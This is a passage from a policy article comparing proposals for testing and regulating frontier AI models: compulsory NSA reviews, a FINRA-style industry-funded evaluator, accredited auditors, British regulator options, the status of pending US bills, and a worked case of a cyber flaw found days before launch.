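Another department might bring more expertise. Some lawmakers have considered Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), in what Transformer described in July as preliminary conversations. Energy has experience with national-security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But it also inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's job of developing new technology, and the agreement gives it a reason to stay friendly with the companies. As a customer for military AI, the War Department would have good reason to want honest tests, but it might care less about dangers to ordinary users.

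### Compulsory reviews and a British regulator

The American AI Security Act would separate some of the work without creating an agency. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, and the NSA would review the models. Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to disclose how it trained the model and tested its safety, and let the NSA examine it. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before launching, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

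The deadline would limit the kind of excessive caution that critics see in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The NSA has no duty to help AI companies grow, but it has a competing duty to collect foreign intelligence. It sometimes does this by exploiting software flaws, and it may want to use a model's hacking abilities as well as protect the public from them. The Commerce Department could also weaken the scheme by writing narrow rules about which models need a review.

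Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the bill with a Republican, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Federation of American Scientists has recommended government-sponsored research centres as outside assessors, which would partly address his objection because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Federal agencies would keep the final decision under that proposal, so the centres could catch the NSA's mistakes without replacing it.

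Britain can either give UK AISI supervisory powers or create a stand-alone regulator beside it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles to the most advanced AI development. Such principles would suit a technology whose tests keep changing, though they also leave a lenient official more discretion than precise rules do.

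The campaign group ControlAI would instead turn AI safety institutes into regulators that could license developers and order shutdowns. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and for any data centre that could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre at that limit would take over three years at full speed to reach the training threshold, so the plan would cover many facilities that could not train a frontier model in a useful time. A new regulator would have to assign staff to them.

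ControlAI would also ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, which would require its regulator to decide when a model had done so. This goes far beyond removing a promotional duty, and it would risk the cooperation UK AISI now gets from companies. A regulator beside the institute could leave that cooperation mostly intact, as long as companies did not treat every conversation with the testers as one with the regulator. They might well do so if the institute had to pass on everything it learned.

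### Evaluators that companies pay for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, is funded by them and is supervised by a federal agency. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to launch a model in the United States. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal of this kind, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing.

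An industry-funded body could pay better salaries than a government office and would not depend on Congress for its budget. But its income would come from the companies it judged. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which earned fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public members than industry members on its board. Public members can also acquire conflicts of interest, so a board with a public majority may not stay independent of industry.

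The comparison with rating agencies is less worrying if companies must use a single evaluator. A security's issuer could take its business to another agency, but an AI company that objected to a strict test would still have to pay the evaluator's fee. During the voluntary phase, however, the company could leave. The body would therefore depend most on its members' goodwill while it was setting its first standards, and later officials might find those standards hard to tighten.

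**Accredited outside evaluators** are an attempt to make an auditor's income independent of the company it audits. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit. If a company can't choose its auditor, an auditor gains less from a reputation for leniency. But the companies with the most to hide could decline to join, and an administration hostile to strict audits could change the accreditation rules.

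The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and reports of serious incidents, with requirements that depend on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By contrast, the White House accord that iDNES.cz describes is voluntary and lets companies hire their own auditors.

Another bill would create an outside board to investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced by House Republicans in November, would place the board in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* explains that the board would have no power to regulate and that a majority of its members would have to approve each investigation. It would resemble the National Transportation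 Safety Board, whose advice the FAA could decline.

### Where the American bills stand

None of these bills seemed close to becoming law in early December 2026. Obernolte and Trahan had divided the Great American AI Act into 11 bills. As a single bill, it would have had to go through as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee passed the bills it received in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). At that time, Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. The relocation clause is further behind. Transformer suggested in July that lawmakers might return to it after the midterm elections.

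The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By the end of that month Trahan was rewriting it and might proceed without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, was before two House committees.

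Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may make stronger rules for developers easier to pass. But the president can veto those rules, and the new House could prefer a different evaluator.

### Splitting the work into three

Vinh Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Kat Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations. They consider the FINRA model a reasonable starting point but would separate three functions it could combine.

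The first function is writing *specifications*, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Nguyen and colleagues want this funded only by neutral sources outside industry. The second is *infrastructure*, the shared tools that let different evaluators run comparable tests. Companies could pay for these tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The third is *evaluation* itself, which Nguyen and colleagues would give to institutions with a record of serving the public. For example, the research organisation RAND could contribute its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

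Specifications need this protection because a lenient one can make an honest test useless. Suppose a model helps with a dangerous cyberattack in 40% of attempts. It fails if the specification sets the limit at 10%, but passes with the same evaluator and the same result if people who want a quick launch have set the limit at 50%. Moving only the testers out of a promotional department would not prevent this.

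Shared tools have a similar weakness, since companies could leave out tests that their models would fail. Such gaps would be easier to notice if someone else wrote the specifications. This separation may also slow learning, because testers often discover what to measure only while testing. Nguyen and colleagues partly allow for this by asking the body to admit that its early results deserve only provisional confidence and to revise its methods regularly. They would also certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model on one day soon goes out of date.

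They propose three levels of disclosure for secret findings. The public would see unclassified ratings, the company would get confidential findings, and details of dangerous abilities would be classified. A small group with security clearances would tell the test designers about current threats, but the government would not write the tests. Allied governments and public-interest groups would also have seats, partly because other countries may not trust a body that American companies pay for.

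The proposal could make evaluations much more trustworthy, but its main gap is that none of the three organisations could stop a launch by a company that ignored them. That power would have to come from a law, or from a rule like the one Hassabis suggests for the later phase of his proposed body.

### The flaw before launch under three designs

In the invented case from the beginning, a model is six days from launch when testers find a simple way to make it help with cyberattacks. The company needs a month to fix the flaw, and a foreign competitor will launch in two weeks.

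Suppose first that the present US centre has **ranked mandates** and must put safety before growth. Its head can tell the company to wait and can cite the ranking if the Commerce Secretary objects. But she can still call the result preliminary, and if she does press for a delay, the company can refuse. She may also need the administration's permission to warn the public. The ranking gives an honest head some support, but the launch probably goes ahead unless the company worries about its reputation or about angering the government.

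If **different bodies handle specifications, infrastructure and evaluation**, the limit for this kind of attack is set before the testers find the flaw. The testers don't have to decide under pressure how much danger is acceptable, and they have no duty to help the company beat its competitor. The public rating can show that the model failed its cyber test without revealing how to repeat the attack. Large customers might then postpone using the model, which would give the company a commercial reason to wait. But if the specifications don't cover this kind of flaw, the evaluators again have to argue about whether it is serious, and the company can launch in the meantime.

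Under **compulsory NSA reviews**, suppose the launch was due on the day the 30-day review ended. The NSA has six days left and can extend the review by 30, which gives the company 36 days for a fix that takes about 30. The company launches roughly 24 days late and 16 days after its competitor. This is the only one of the three designs that can require the company to wait, and the delay causes it a real loss. The public may learn only that the launch is late, and would have to trust the NSA that the flaw was serious and the fix worked.
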